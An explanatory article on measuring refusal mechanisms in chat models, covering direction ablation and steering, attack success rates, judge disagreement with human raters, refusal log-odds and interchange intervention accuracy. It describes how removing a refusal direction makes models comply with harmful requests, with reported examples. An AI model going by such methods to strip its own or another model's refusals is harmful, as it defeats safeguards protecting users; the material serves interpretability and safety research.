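# How refusal mechanism claims are scored: ablation and steering results, circuit criteria and interchange intervention accuracy

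## What does a claim about a refusal mechanism say, and what kinds of test bear on it?

A chat model is a language model trained to converse with users, and it refuses when it declines a request instead of carrying it out. Developers deliberately train models to do this. They first train a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further, on far fewer examples) to follow harmless instructions and turn down harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of each outcome. One chat model, asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, lists them. Another, asked for a defamatory article about a US president, replies that it cannot write one and asks whether it can help with something else.

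Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts, including what happens between a request and the model's refusal. This matters for safety because a developer who knows how refusal comes about can better tell when it will fail. Researchers usually support their explanations with a number, such as how often the model still refuses after they disable part of it, or how much of the refusal signal a small set of parts can reproduce. These numbers measure different things, but much of the difficulty in comparing them comes from claims like "this component is responsible for refusal", which a reader can take in at least three ways.

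### Inside a chat model

A chat model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to mark where the reply should start, and Arditi and colleagues focus on the activity at those tokens. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which at first encodes only that token. The stream passes through a series of layers, each of which adds to it twice. First, the layer's attention heads, which run in parallel, add information from earlier tokens. Then its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each token's stream separately and adds the result. If h is the stream at one token, a layer computes h′ = h + attention(h and the streams at earlier tokens), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

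An activation is the value that any of these parts takes for a given input. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A model that is about to refuse may give a high logit to the "I" of "I cannot", while one that is about to answer may give a high logit to "Sure".

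We can also treat the stream h as a point in a high-dimensional space and measure how far it lies along a chosen direction. A direction is a unit vector v, and the coordinate of h along it is the number vᵀh. A refusal direction is one whose removal lowers refusal and whose addition raises it. Some claims about refusal concern a coordinate of this kind, and others concern heads, MLPs or the connections between them. Here, "component" means any of these.

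### Ablating, steering and interchanging

Researchers test a claim by changing something inside the network while it runs, letting the remaining layers run as usual, and reading the output. Suppose, in an invented example, that the stream at some layer has only two numbers, and the first is the coordinate under study. The defamation request puts the stream at (6, 2), and the yoga request puts it at (1, 5).

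Ablation removes the component's own value to test what the model loses without it. Setting the coordinate to zero on the defamation request gives (0, 2). Setting it to its average over the two requests gives (3.5, 2). If the model then writes the article, the refusal depended on the removed value. The choice of replacement matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation and call the mean slightly more principled. In the example, no request puts the coordinate at zero, so zero ablation gives the later layers an input unlike either of those they normally get.

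Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to see what behaviour results. Adding 4 to the coordinate on the yoga request gives (5, 5), and the researcher checks whether the model refuses to discuss yoga. The researcher can add any amount, but adding 40 would give activations far from those that any real request produces.

An interchange intervention uses two runs. In the first, the researcher runs the model on a source input, here the defamation request, and saves the component's value. In the second, the researcher runs the model on a base input, here the yoga request, but replaces the component's value with the saved one, which gives (6, 5). If the model refuses, the component carried something that makes the difference between answering and refusing. Using the yoga request as the source and the defamation request as the base gives (1, 2). The component only takes values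 that some input produces, although the combination (6, 5) may still be one that the later layers never receive in a normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this less disruptive than ablation. Many papers call the operation activation patching, a name that some also use for ablation.

An interchange can reveal a component only if the component's value differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. The yoga and defamation requests are a poor pair because they differ in topic and in the form of text requested, as well as in harmfulness. A component that tracked only whether the request was for a list or an article would also differ between them. Requests for a defamatory article and a factual article about the same president would make a better pair.

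### Control, mediation and mechanism

The phrase "responsible for refusal" can mean any of three claims, which these operations let us separate. All three go beyond the observation that refusal is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. In *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their running example. They note that a layer's activations can correlate with refusal even if the layer plays no part in it, because earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

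A claim about control describes the effect of an intervention, such as "Adding this direction at layer 12 makes the model refuse requests that it would otherwise answer." Researchers can test it directly by measuring behavioural rates or logits with and without the intervention, and the change is the evidence. The refusal rate is the share of responses that a rule, a classifier or a person labels as refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests whose response a judge labels as harmful compliance. The refusal log-odds and the logit difference instead measure the model's tendency towards refusal at the next token.

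That evidence doesn't show whether the model ever uses the component in this way when nobody intervenes. Joshi and colleagues distinguish a control handle from an internal causal variable. A direction that reliably shifts a model towards refusal is a control handle, but saying that the model has a refusal variable there is a stronger claim. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the intervention may work through a shortcut outside the model's ordinary computation. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, apply the same caution to the layers after the intervention, where the connections that carry the effect of steering to the output need not be those that produce refusal in the unsteered model.

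A claim about mediation describes how the unmodified model produces a behaviour. An example, again with an invented figure, is "60 per cent of the rise in refusal log-odds when a harmful request replaces a harmless one passes through this direction at layer 12." The harmful content of the request is the cause, refusal is the effect, and the component carries a stated share of the effect between them. Measuring that share requires a clean run, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted run, which does not. The difference between the two runs is the total effect. One then restores the component in the corrupted run, or disrupts it in the clean run, and measures how much of the difference returns or disappears.

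A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to produce a behaviour. Its faithfulness score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the model recovers when only the circuit keeps its clean values. Its ablation loss is the share of that gap lost when only the circuit is corrupted. Two further criteria are completeness, which tests whether the circuit is missing any parts that contribute to the behaviour, and minimality, which tests whether it includes any that don't.

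The share a circuit recovers is measured against the gap between the original run and a particular corrupted run. The corrupted run may be a harmless request or, as in one of the designs of Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, the same harmful request with the refusal direction removed. In that design, a score of 90 per cent would mean that the circuit recovers nine tenths of what the removal destroyed, not nine tenths of the effect of harmful content. For this reason, they test separately whether a direction controls behaviour, which earlier connections rebuild its coordinate, which later connections transmit its effect, and how much the coordinate itself mediates.

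Even a full share would not show what the component's value stands for. It might stand for "this request is harmful", for "refuse", or for a topic such as crime that correlates with both in the test prompts. Choosing between these readings means making a claim about mechanism, such as "The model computes whether the request is harmful, computes from that whether to refuse, and opens its reply accordingly." *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark and study of language-model safety across languages, attributes roughly this kind of claim to Zhao and colleagues (2025). It reports that they locate a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it.

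Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one, gives such sentences an exact form. On the account of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, one writes down a high-level model, a small causal model with named variables and a rule for computing each from the others. One also writes down an alignment map, the function that says which part of the network carries which variable. For the sentence above the variables are Harmful, Refuse and Opening, in a chain. The chain makes predictions that a share does not:

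- Give Harmful the value "yes" on the yoga request and leave the rest to run. Refuse should turn to "yes", and the model should decline to talk about yoga.
- Give Refuse the value "no" on the defamation request. The model should comply, even though Harmful still has the value "yes".
- Give Harmful the value "yes" on the yoga request but hold Refuse at "no". The model should answer, because in a chain Harmful has no other route to the output.

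In a rival high-level model, either variable can cause a refusal by itself. This model agrees with the chain about the yoga request when only Harmful is changed, but disagrees about the other two cases. Interchange interventions can test these predictions because they set a part of the network to the value it has on an input where the variable is "yes" or "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If the network refuses every harmful request in the set, the inputs alone never give Harmful and Refuse different values, so a researcher needs requests on which the two differ.

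The three claims differ in strength. If the chain and the alignment map are correct, then the part of the network that carries Refuse also mediates the whole effect of harmful content, and switching its value controls whether the model refuses. The converse does not hold. Geiger and colleagues observe that a causal model with two variables, input and output, can represent any behaviour, so behavioural agreement alone does not constrain what happens in between. Their framework describes mediation as a chain of three variables. A mechanism claim also specifies what each variable is and how it depends on the others.

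All three families of measure can start from the same output, such as the logits at the end of the prompt, but they use different standards of comparison. Behavioural tests compare the rate after an intervention with the rate without it. Circuit scores use the gap between a clean and a corrupted run as the reference, and interchange accuracy compares the output with predictions that researchers have to write down. A refusal rate of 5 per cent after ablation, a faithfulness score of 95 per cent and an interchange accuracy of 95 per cent are therefore not on the same scale.

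### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues describe their single direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". "Necessary" here means that ablating the direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and "sufficient" means that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In this literature, both words are shorthand for experimental results and don't have their strict logical sense, in which A is necessary for B only if B never occurs without A.

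Heimersheim and Nanda also use "necessary" and "sufficient" for interchange interventions, in a related but different sense. A component is necessary to maintain a behaviour if putting its corrupted value into a clean run breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient to restore the behaviour if putting its clean value into a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. They use logic gates to show why neither property implies the other. For example, two heads, A and B, might each become active on harmful requests, and a later component might trigger refusal either when at least one of them is active or only when both are.

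| Intervention | Refusal needs A or B | Refusal needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, A takes its harmless value | refuses | complies |
| Harmful request, A and B take their harmless values | complies | complies |
| Harmless request, A takes its harmful value | refuses | complies |
| Harmless request, A and B take their harmful values | refuses | refuses |

Head A is sufficient but not necessary in the "or" arrangement, and necessary but not sufficient in the "and" arrangement. A does the same thing in both networks, which differ only in how the later component combines the heads. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests, on one head at a time, would call A unimportant in one of the networks.

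The result also depends on what value replaces the original one. Some part of a model presumably helps it produce English sentences at all. Setting that part to zero would garble refusals along with everything else, so the ablation test would count it as necessary for refusal. Swapping in its value from another English request would leave it nearly unchanged, so the interchange test would not count it as necessary. Both results can be correct, because ablation tests what refusal relies on, while interchange tests what distinguishes a refused request from an answered one.

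The choice of prompts also limits the claim. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are evidence only about the distribution of prompts in the experiment. A direction that is necessary for refusing one hundred plainly worded requests may not be necessary for refusing requests in another language or in the middle of a long conversation. In full, "the direction is necessary for refusal" means something like "On this set of harmful requests, setting the coordinate to zero at every layer and token lowers the refusal rate by this much." The longer version specifies everything another researcher would have to keep fixed to check the claim.

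Joshi and colleagues are stricter still, treating necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input (had the component been absent, this reply would have been different). They argue that an average effect over many prompts cannot establish necessity, and they ask for a structural model that specifies what stays fixed while the component changes. They are right about averages, because knowing that the refusal rate fell by half does not reveal which requests the component mattered for. A structural model seems easier to provide for a neural network than in medicine or economics, where no one can rerun the same patient or the same year. With the prompt and the decoding procedure fixed, a researcher can rerun the same request and change only one component. The researcher must still choose what "absent" means, since the component could be set to zero, to its mean or to its value from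 another request, and these choices may give different answers. Passing both tests on every prompt would still not show that a component is unique, because a different component could pass them too.

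## What do attack success rate, refusal rate and logit difference measure?

Arditi and colleagues base their claim that one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal on two experiments, which later studies have often repeated in some form. They tested 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the first experiment, each model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. It did so once normally and once with its refusal coordinate set to zero at every layer and token. In the second, each model responded to 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, with and without the direction added at one layer. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests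 and few of the harmless ones. Ablation made them refuse far fewer harmful requests, and addition made them refuse harmless ones.

Each of these results is a share of 100 responses, so the standard error of a rate p is √(p(1 − p)/100). That is 5 percentage points when p is 50 per cent and about 2 when p is 5 per cent. The standard error accounts only for chance in the selection of requests. It excludes mistakes in judging whether a response is a refusal, which can be larger.

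### Labelling a response

The simplest way to label responses is to search them for set phrases. Arditi and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". Their refusal score, a form of refusal rate, is the share of responses counted as refusals. They measure harmfulness separately with Meta's Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to classify content, which labels each response as safe or unsafe against a list of eleven kinds of harm. Their safety score is the share of responses labeled safe.

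They need both scores because some responses don't refuse but are harmless, and others refuse but are still harmful. The two less obvious cells of this table contain their own examples, all from models without the refusal direction.

| | Llama Guard 2 labels it safe | Llama Guard 2 labels it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a refusal phrase | An ordinary refusal | Qwen 72B begins "As an AI language model, I cannot" and then outlines what the user asked for |
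| Contains no refusal phrase | Llama-3 70B, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explains that it is round. Gemma 7B, asked how to make a bomb, gives something close to a recipe for a bath bomb | An ordinary harmful answer |

A refusal rate of 5 per cent doesn't imply an attack success rate (ASR) of 95 per cent. ASR comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. In studies of refusal mechanisms, the "attack" is a change made inside the network. To compare their intervention with jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with its own classifier for deciding whether an attack succeeded.

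In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. They translated the responses into English and used another classifier, WildGuard, to label each one as a refusal or as compliance. A mistranslation can therefore change the compliance rate even if WildGuard labels the translated text correctly. Researchers usually check these classifiers against human raters, but few studies have the resources for people to read every response.

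### Ruling out a broken model

A model that produced random words would have a refusal rate of zero, because its output would contain no apologies. To attribute a fall in refusals to a refusal component, researchers therefore have to show that the model otherwise works as before.

Arditi and colleagues did this by running standard tests on versions of the models with the same removal built in permanently. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, ARC of science questions, and GSM8K of grade-school maths problems. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on all three tests changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. Among the smaller models, Qwen 7B was an exception, losing 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K.

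On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular falsehoods, all 13 models did worse, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes categories such as conspiracies and stereotypes, where a good answer is close to a refusal. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, for example, an unmodified model rejects the premise. This would make the drop a side effect of removing refusal, but the scores are also consistent with the direction carrying something broader, such as a general readiness to contradict the user.

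These tests limit how much of the result could be explained by general damage to the model. They do not show that the intervention affected only refusal, because a set of maths problems doesn't measure changes in tone, caution or honesty.

### The same removal with different success rates

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the software places before the user's request. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt, and Arditi and colleagues also measured ASR without one. They made the same removal inside each model both times.

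| Model | ASR with the default system prompt | ASR without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The two ASRs for Llama-2 70B, 4.4 and 62.9 per cent, could lead readers to opposite conclusions about how much the direction matters in that model. Llama-2's default system prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's just describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to the modified Qwen models, ASR fell only to 75.5 per cent for the 7B model and 78.0 per cent for the 14B. They also tested twelve different system prompts, across which ASR averaged 30.0 per cent for Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7 per cent for Qwen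 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

They tentatively suggest that Llama-2 responds more to system-level instructions. If so, this could happen in at least two ways. The system prompt might produce refusals by a route that the removal leaves intact, or it might strengthen what remains of the same route. ASR can't distinguish between these mechanisms.

An ASR also has to be compared with its value without the intervention. On plain requests, HarmBench reports ASRs of 0.0 per cent for Llama-2 7B and 7.0 per cent for Qwen 7B, so the removal raised them by 22.6 and 72.2 points. A high starting value limits how far the ASR can rise. Wang and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B complied with 57 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba before ablation and 87 per cent after it, a rise of 30 points out of a possible 43.

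Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) generalize these points in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat an observed ASR as an estimate of a probability, which one has to define by specifying a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the test conditions. Two ASRs are worth comparing only if they are valid estimates of comparable probabilities. The authors give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Even a huge sample would not make that comparison meaningful. The paper covers attacks made through prompts, not those that need access to a model's weights, but an ablation study also compares two ASRs, so the same conditions apply.

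Attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts per request. Arditi and colleagues generated one response per request using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Other studies sample many responses and count a success if any of them is harmful. A model with a 5 per cent chance of complying on each try would score 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰) with twenty tries, even though the model itself is unchanged.

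### How far judges disagree with people

In this literature, a "judge" is whatever decides that a response counts as harmful compliance, usually another language model. Suppose that a share α of responses is truly harmful, and that the judge flags a share t of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones. The measured rate is then

ASR = αt + (1 − α)f.

With α at 50 per cent and t at 90 per cent, the measured ASR is 50 per cent if f is 10 per cent, and 60 per cent if f is 30 per cent. An intervention can change f because it can affect how a model writes as well as what it agrees to do. If an ablated model rambles about a dangerous topic without helping, f may rise, and researchers would count the resulting rise in measured ASR as an effect on refusal.

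The worst recent results for judges are in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares four widely used judges with human labels. The study put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models using five attack methods. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges' average accuracy was 57 per cent by one of the paper's figures and 53 per cent by another. HarmBench's own classifier fell as low as 45 per cent on one model's responses to plain requests. Combining judges didn't help much, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong label.

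These figures come from a sample that is hard to judge. Another judge had first screened all the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. People rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives the harmful share as 78 per cent, but 1,437 is only 22 per cent of the total. If the counts are correct, more than three quarters of the responses the first judge flagged were false positives.

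Studies that check a more ordinary mix of responses find much better agreement. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, remove and add refusal directions in several kinds of language model. Two raters, who did not know which model or condition a response came from, labelled 300 responses and agreed on 89.0 per cent. Bosco and Srinivasan excluded the 34 responses that the raters did not resolve. Their main judge, Llama Guard 3, matched the raters' consensus on 94.8 per cent of the 97 responses that had stored verdicts. In all five disagreements, it called a safe response harmful.

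The two findings are compatible. If a judge is always right on the four fifths of responses that are easy and right 57 per cent of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is 91 per cent. Its errors can still distort a comparison between conditions if the hard responses are spread unevenly over them, as they may have been in Bosco and Srinivasan's data. As a control, they removed a random direction from one model, to check that its refusals did not disappear under just any disturbance. The ASR for this control was 32.3 per cent according to the judge, but 5.9 per cent, or one response in 17, according to the human raters. After removal of the real direction, the human raters' ASR was 60.7 per cent. The samples are small, but the human labels suggest a much clearer difference between removing the real direction and removing a random one than the judge's figure for the control did.

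Judges can overcount or undercount unsafe responses. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of refusal steering in models that take audio input, compares a judge's labels with human labels for 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe responses and missed 3 unsafe ones, so it labelled 45.2 per cent as unsafe, compared with 37.2 per cent for the human labels. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of vulnerabilities tied to time and language, the judge missed 26 harmful responses out of 270 and wrongly flagged only about ten, so the reported ASR was too low.

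*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also find harmful. For *SARSteer*'s sample, precision is 183/226, or 81 per cent, and the correction lowers the ASR from 45.2 to 36.6 per cent. This is still below 37.2 per cent because the correction can't restore the three harmful responses the judge missed. If a judge's errors were mostly missed harmful responses, the correction would move the ASR further from the true rate.

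Errors of this size are too small to explain a rise like Qwen 7B's from 7.0 to 79.2 per cent, but they matter when a claim depends on a difference of ten or twenty points, or on a control that is supposed to show no effect.

### Refusal log-odds and logit difference

Generating and labelling thousands of responses is slow, so researchers often use a number they can read from the model before it writes anything. Models tend to open refusals with the same few tokens. For Gemma and Llama models, Arditi and colleagues use only the token for "I", as in "I cannot", and for Qwen they also include the "As" of "As an AI". Let P be the total probability of these tokens at the end of the prompt. The refusal log-odds are

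M = log(P / (1 − P)),

with the natural logarithm. M is zero when a refusal opening is as likely as not, and it keeps growing as P approaches 1. This lets researchers distinguish a probability of 99 per cent from one of 99.99 per cent, which a count of refusals over 100 requests can't do.

Wang and colleagues call this formula the "refusal score", but Arditi and colleagues use that name for phrase matching. Wang and colleagues have to choose new tokens for each language, because a Thai refusal doesn't open with "I".

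The same change in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting value. Each row below shows a fall of 4, which divides the odds by about 55.

| Refusal log-odds | Chance of a refusal opening | Change in chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 99.3% to 73.1% | −26 points |
| 2 to −2 | 88.1% to 11.9% | −76 points |
| −1 to −5 | 26.9% to 0.7% | −26 points |

If an intervention lowers the log-odds of opening with a refusal from 5 to 1, the probability of a refusal opening falls from 99 to 73 per cent. About a quarter of the refusal openings disappear if the model samples its responses. If it uses greedy decoding and has one refusal token, it still opens with that token every time. The component would therefore look important to a reader who saw only the 80 per cent drop in log-odds, and irrelevant to one who saw only the refusal rate under greedy decoding.

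A mean log-odds can favour refusal even when the model is unlikely to refuse some of the requests. Suppose one request has log-odds of 9 and another has −1. Their mean is 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98 per cent, but the model has only a 27 per cent chance of opening with a refusal on the second request. Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to harmless requests and found a mean of 7.7 for Llama-3 8B and 0.13 for Llama-3 70B, over 32 requests each. Both means favour refusal, but 0.13 corresponds to a probability of only 53 per cent, and some of the 70B model's requests could easily have had log-odds well below zero.

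The log-odds also concern only the first token of the reply. The reply that corrects the flat-Earth request begins "I'm happy to help!", and "I" counts as a refusal token for Llama-3. Qwen 72B's "As an AI language model, I cannot" would raise the log-odds although a harmful answer follows, and a refusal that began with "Unfortunately" would lower them. Arditi and colleagues present the measure as an efficient proxy, and it is a good one when a model's refusals and compliant answers begin differently. An intervention that changes how the model phrases its replies could weaken the link between the log-odds and refusal without changing which requests the model complies with.

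The logit difference is narrower still. One chooses a refusal token and a compliance token, such as "I" and "Sure", and subtracts the second logit from the first. Softmax divides the exponential of every logit by the same total, so the total cancels and

logit("I") − logit("Sure") = log(p("I") / p("Sure")).

The logit difference is therefore the log-odds of one token against one other, whereas M compares the refusal tokens with the rest of the vocabulary. The two can have opposite signs. If "I" has a probability of 20 per cent, "Sure" has 2 per cent and all other tokens share 78 per cent, the logit difference is log 10, or 2.3, which favours refusal. The refusal log-odds are log(0.2/0.8), or −1.4, which favours something else. Whether the model refuses depends on those other tokens, which the logit difference leaves out.

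Researchers accept this because the logit difference, unlike probabilities and counts of refusals, can easily be split into contributions from individual components. Apart from a rescaling step, each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream, and that stream is itself the sum of what the heads and MLPs have added.

### The refusal gap

A direction that made the model refuse more, whatever the request, would pass both the ablation test on harmful requests and the addition test on harmless ones. Developers want a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and measuring that requires applying the same intervention to both kinds of request.

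In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) use the refusal gap, which is the share of harmful requests the model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. The gap is zero if the model refuses every request or none. The models they study apply the same block of layers several times, and each pass is called a loop. Running fewer loops saves computation but makes these models refuse less reliably.

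Removing a refusal direction from Ouro-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 95 to 13 per cent when it ran at full depth. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 15 to 5 per cent. The gap between the two rates therefore shrank from 80 to 8 percentage points, so the model lost nearly all of its tendency to refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Removal had less effect on two related models. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 to 75 per cent in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version with extra training in reasoning, and from 95 to 89 per cent in the larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

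They then ran the models for a single loop and added the direction to see whether it would restore what the shorter run had lost.

| Model, run for one loop | Gap before addition | Gap after addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | +0.35 | +0.37 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | −0.17 | +0.22 |

In Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, adding the direction to a one-loop run raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts. This only made the models more reluctant in general, but someone who measured only the refusal rate would have reported that it restored refusal. Ouro-1.4B was also the model in which removing the direction at full depth nearly erased the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests. It therefore needed the direction to tell the requests apart at full depth, but adding the direction to a one-loop run did not restore that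 distinction.

In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, by contrast, refusals of harmful requests rose from 32 to 91 per cent, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 49 to 69 per cent. The gap between the two rates (harmful minus harmless) therefore rose by 0.39, from −0.17 to 0.22. Azizi and colleagues attribute the change to this particular direction, because the gap was −0.05 when they added a random direction of the same length. That is still 0.12 above the starting value, so disturbing the model in any way may account for part of the rise.

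Papers should report the gap alongside the two refusal rates that produce it. Refusal rates of 13 and 5 per cent give a gap of 0.08, and so do rates of 98 and 90 per cent, even though the first model answers almost every request and the second refuses almost every one. Labelling errors also affect the gap, more so if the labeller errs differently on harmful and harmless requests.

### Rates without predictions

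After the removal, Ouro-1.4B still refused 13 per cent of the harmful requests. The claim that the direction controls refusal does not specify which ones. They might be the most extreme requests, those with an obvious keyword, or a random subset, and each possibility would suggest a different explanation of what the rest of the network is doing. Two interventions could also leave the same refusal rate with no refused request in common.

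Log-odds and logit differences give a value for each request, but the claim doesn't specify what that value should be on the yoga request after an intervention, so no single result can count against it. Predicting the result requires a stated causal model, such as the chain from Harmful to Refuse to Opening. Under that model, switching Harmful to "yes" should produce a refusal, so an answer about flexibility and back pain would count as an error.

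## What does interchange intervention accuracy measure?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often a stated causal model correctly predicts a network's output after a swap. A researcher who claims that the network computes Harmful, then Refuse, then Opening can work out what each swap should do, carry it out and check the output. The procedure has six steps.

1. State a high-level model, including the values each variable can take.
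2. Choose an alignment map, which might assign one coordinate at layer 12 to Refuse.
3. Draw two inputs, a base and a source.
4. Carry out the interchange in the network, running it on the base while the aligned part takes its value from the source.
5. Make the same swap in the high-level model: find the variable's value on the source, and compute the output for the base with the variable held at that value.
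6. Check whether the two outputs match, repeat for other pairs, and divide the number of matches by the number of swaps.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a formula for one variable V. With slightly simpler notation, it is

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[ H(b, V ← V(s)) = κ( N(b, Z ← Z(s)) ) ].

n is the number of inputs, and the sums run over every base b and every source s. H is the high-level model, and V(s) is the value V has when H runs on the source. H(b, V ← V(s)) is the output of H on the base when V is held at its source value. N is the network, Z is the part that the alignment map assigns to V, and Z(s) is its value on the source. The function κ converts the network's raw output into one of the outputs H can produce, for example by taking the highest-scoring token. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the two sides agree and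 0 otherwise.

The formula counts each pair in both orders, because putting a harmful request's value into a harmless one is a different experiment from the reverse. Two hundred requests give 40,000 ordered pairs, so researchers usually test a random sample. Because the pairs share requests, all 40,000 results are less informative than 40,000 independent trials.

### A network that is always right and scores 81.25 per cent

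Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should return "true" only if both are true. It has two internal units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1, and a positive output means "true".

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
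| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

The network's output is correct on all four inputs. In the high-level model, V₁ is a copy of the first input, V₂ is a copy of the second, and the output is true if both are true. The alignment map assigns h₁ to V₁ and h₂ to V₂.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first variable in the high-level model makes V₁ true and leaves V₂ true, so the output should be true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.50, which gives −0.05, or "false". The swap fails because h₁ also depends on the second input. On (1, 1), the second input adds 0.05 to h₁, and the network's output is above zero only because of small extra amounts like this.

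Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and with two variables there are 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the high-level model's in six of them, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25 per cent. In all six, the network returns "false" and the high-level model returns "true". In four of the six, the network's output is exactly zero, which counts as "false". If zero counted as "true", the score would be 93.75 per cent.

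The errors also follow a pattern that the score doesn't show. The high-level model predicts that four of the 32 swaps should turn a false answer into a true one, and the network fails all four. Most of the matches come from swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, which is one reason to compare any IIA with the score of a part that does nothing.

Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on one of the failed swaps. A single weight update raised the IIA to 100 per cent without changing the network's ordinary answers to any of the four possible inputs. A test of inputs and outputs alone therefore could not tell the networks before and after the update apart.

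### Learning a direction for each variable

A low score can also come from a poor alignment map. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a second network for the same task, whose weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and the network again answers all four inputs correctly. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, although the high-level model predicts "true". Over all 32 swaps, the accuracy is 93.75 per cent. But if we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂, and swapping these instead of the units gives 100 per cent. The high-level model was right, but each of its variables corresponded to a combination of both units.

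For a single direction v, the swap is

h_new = h_base + (vᵀh_source − vᵀh_base) v,

which changes the coordinate along v and nothing else. A variable that needs several directions has several coordinates, and the swap replaces them all. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), a study of how to diagnose imperfect abstractions, notes that swapping individual neurons assumes a variable sits in a particular set of them, while networks often spread it over overlapping directions.

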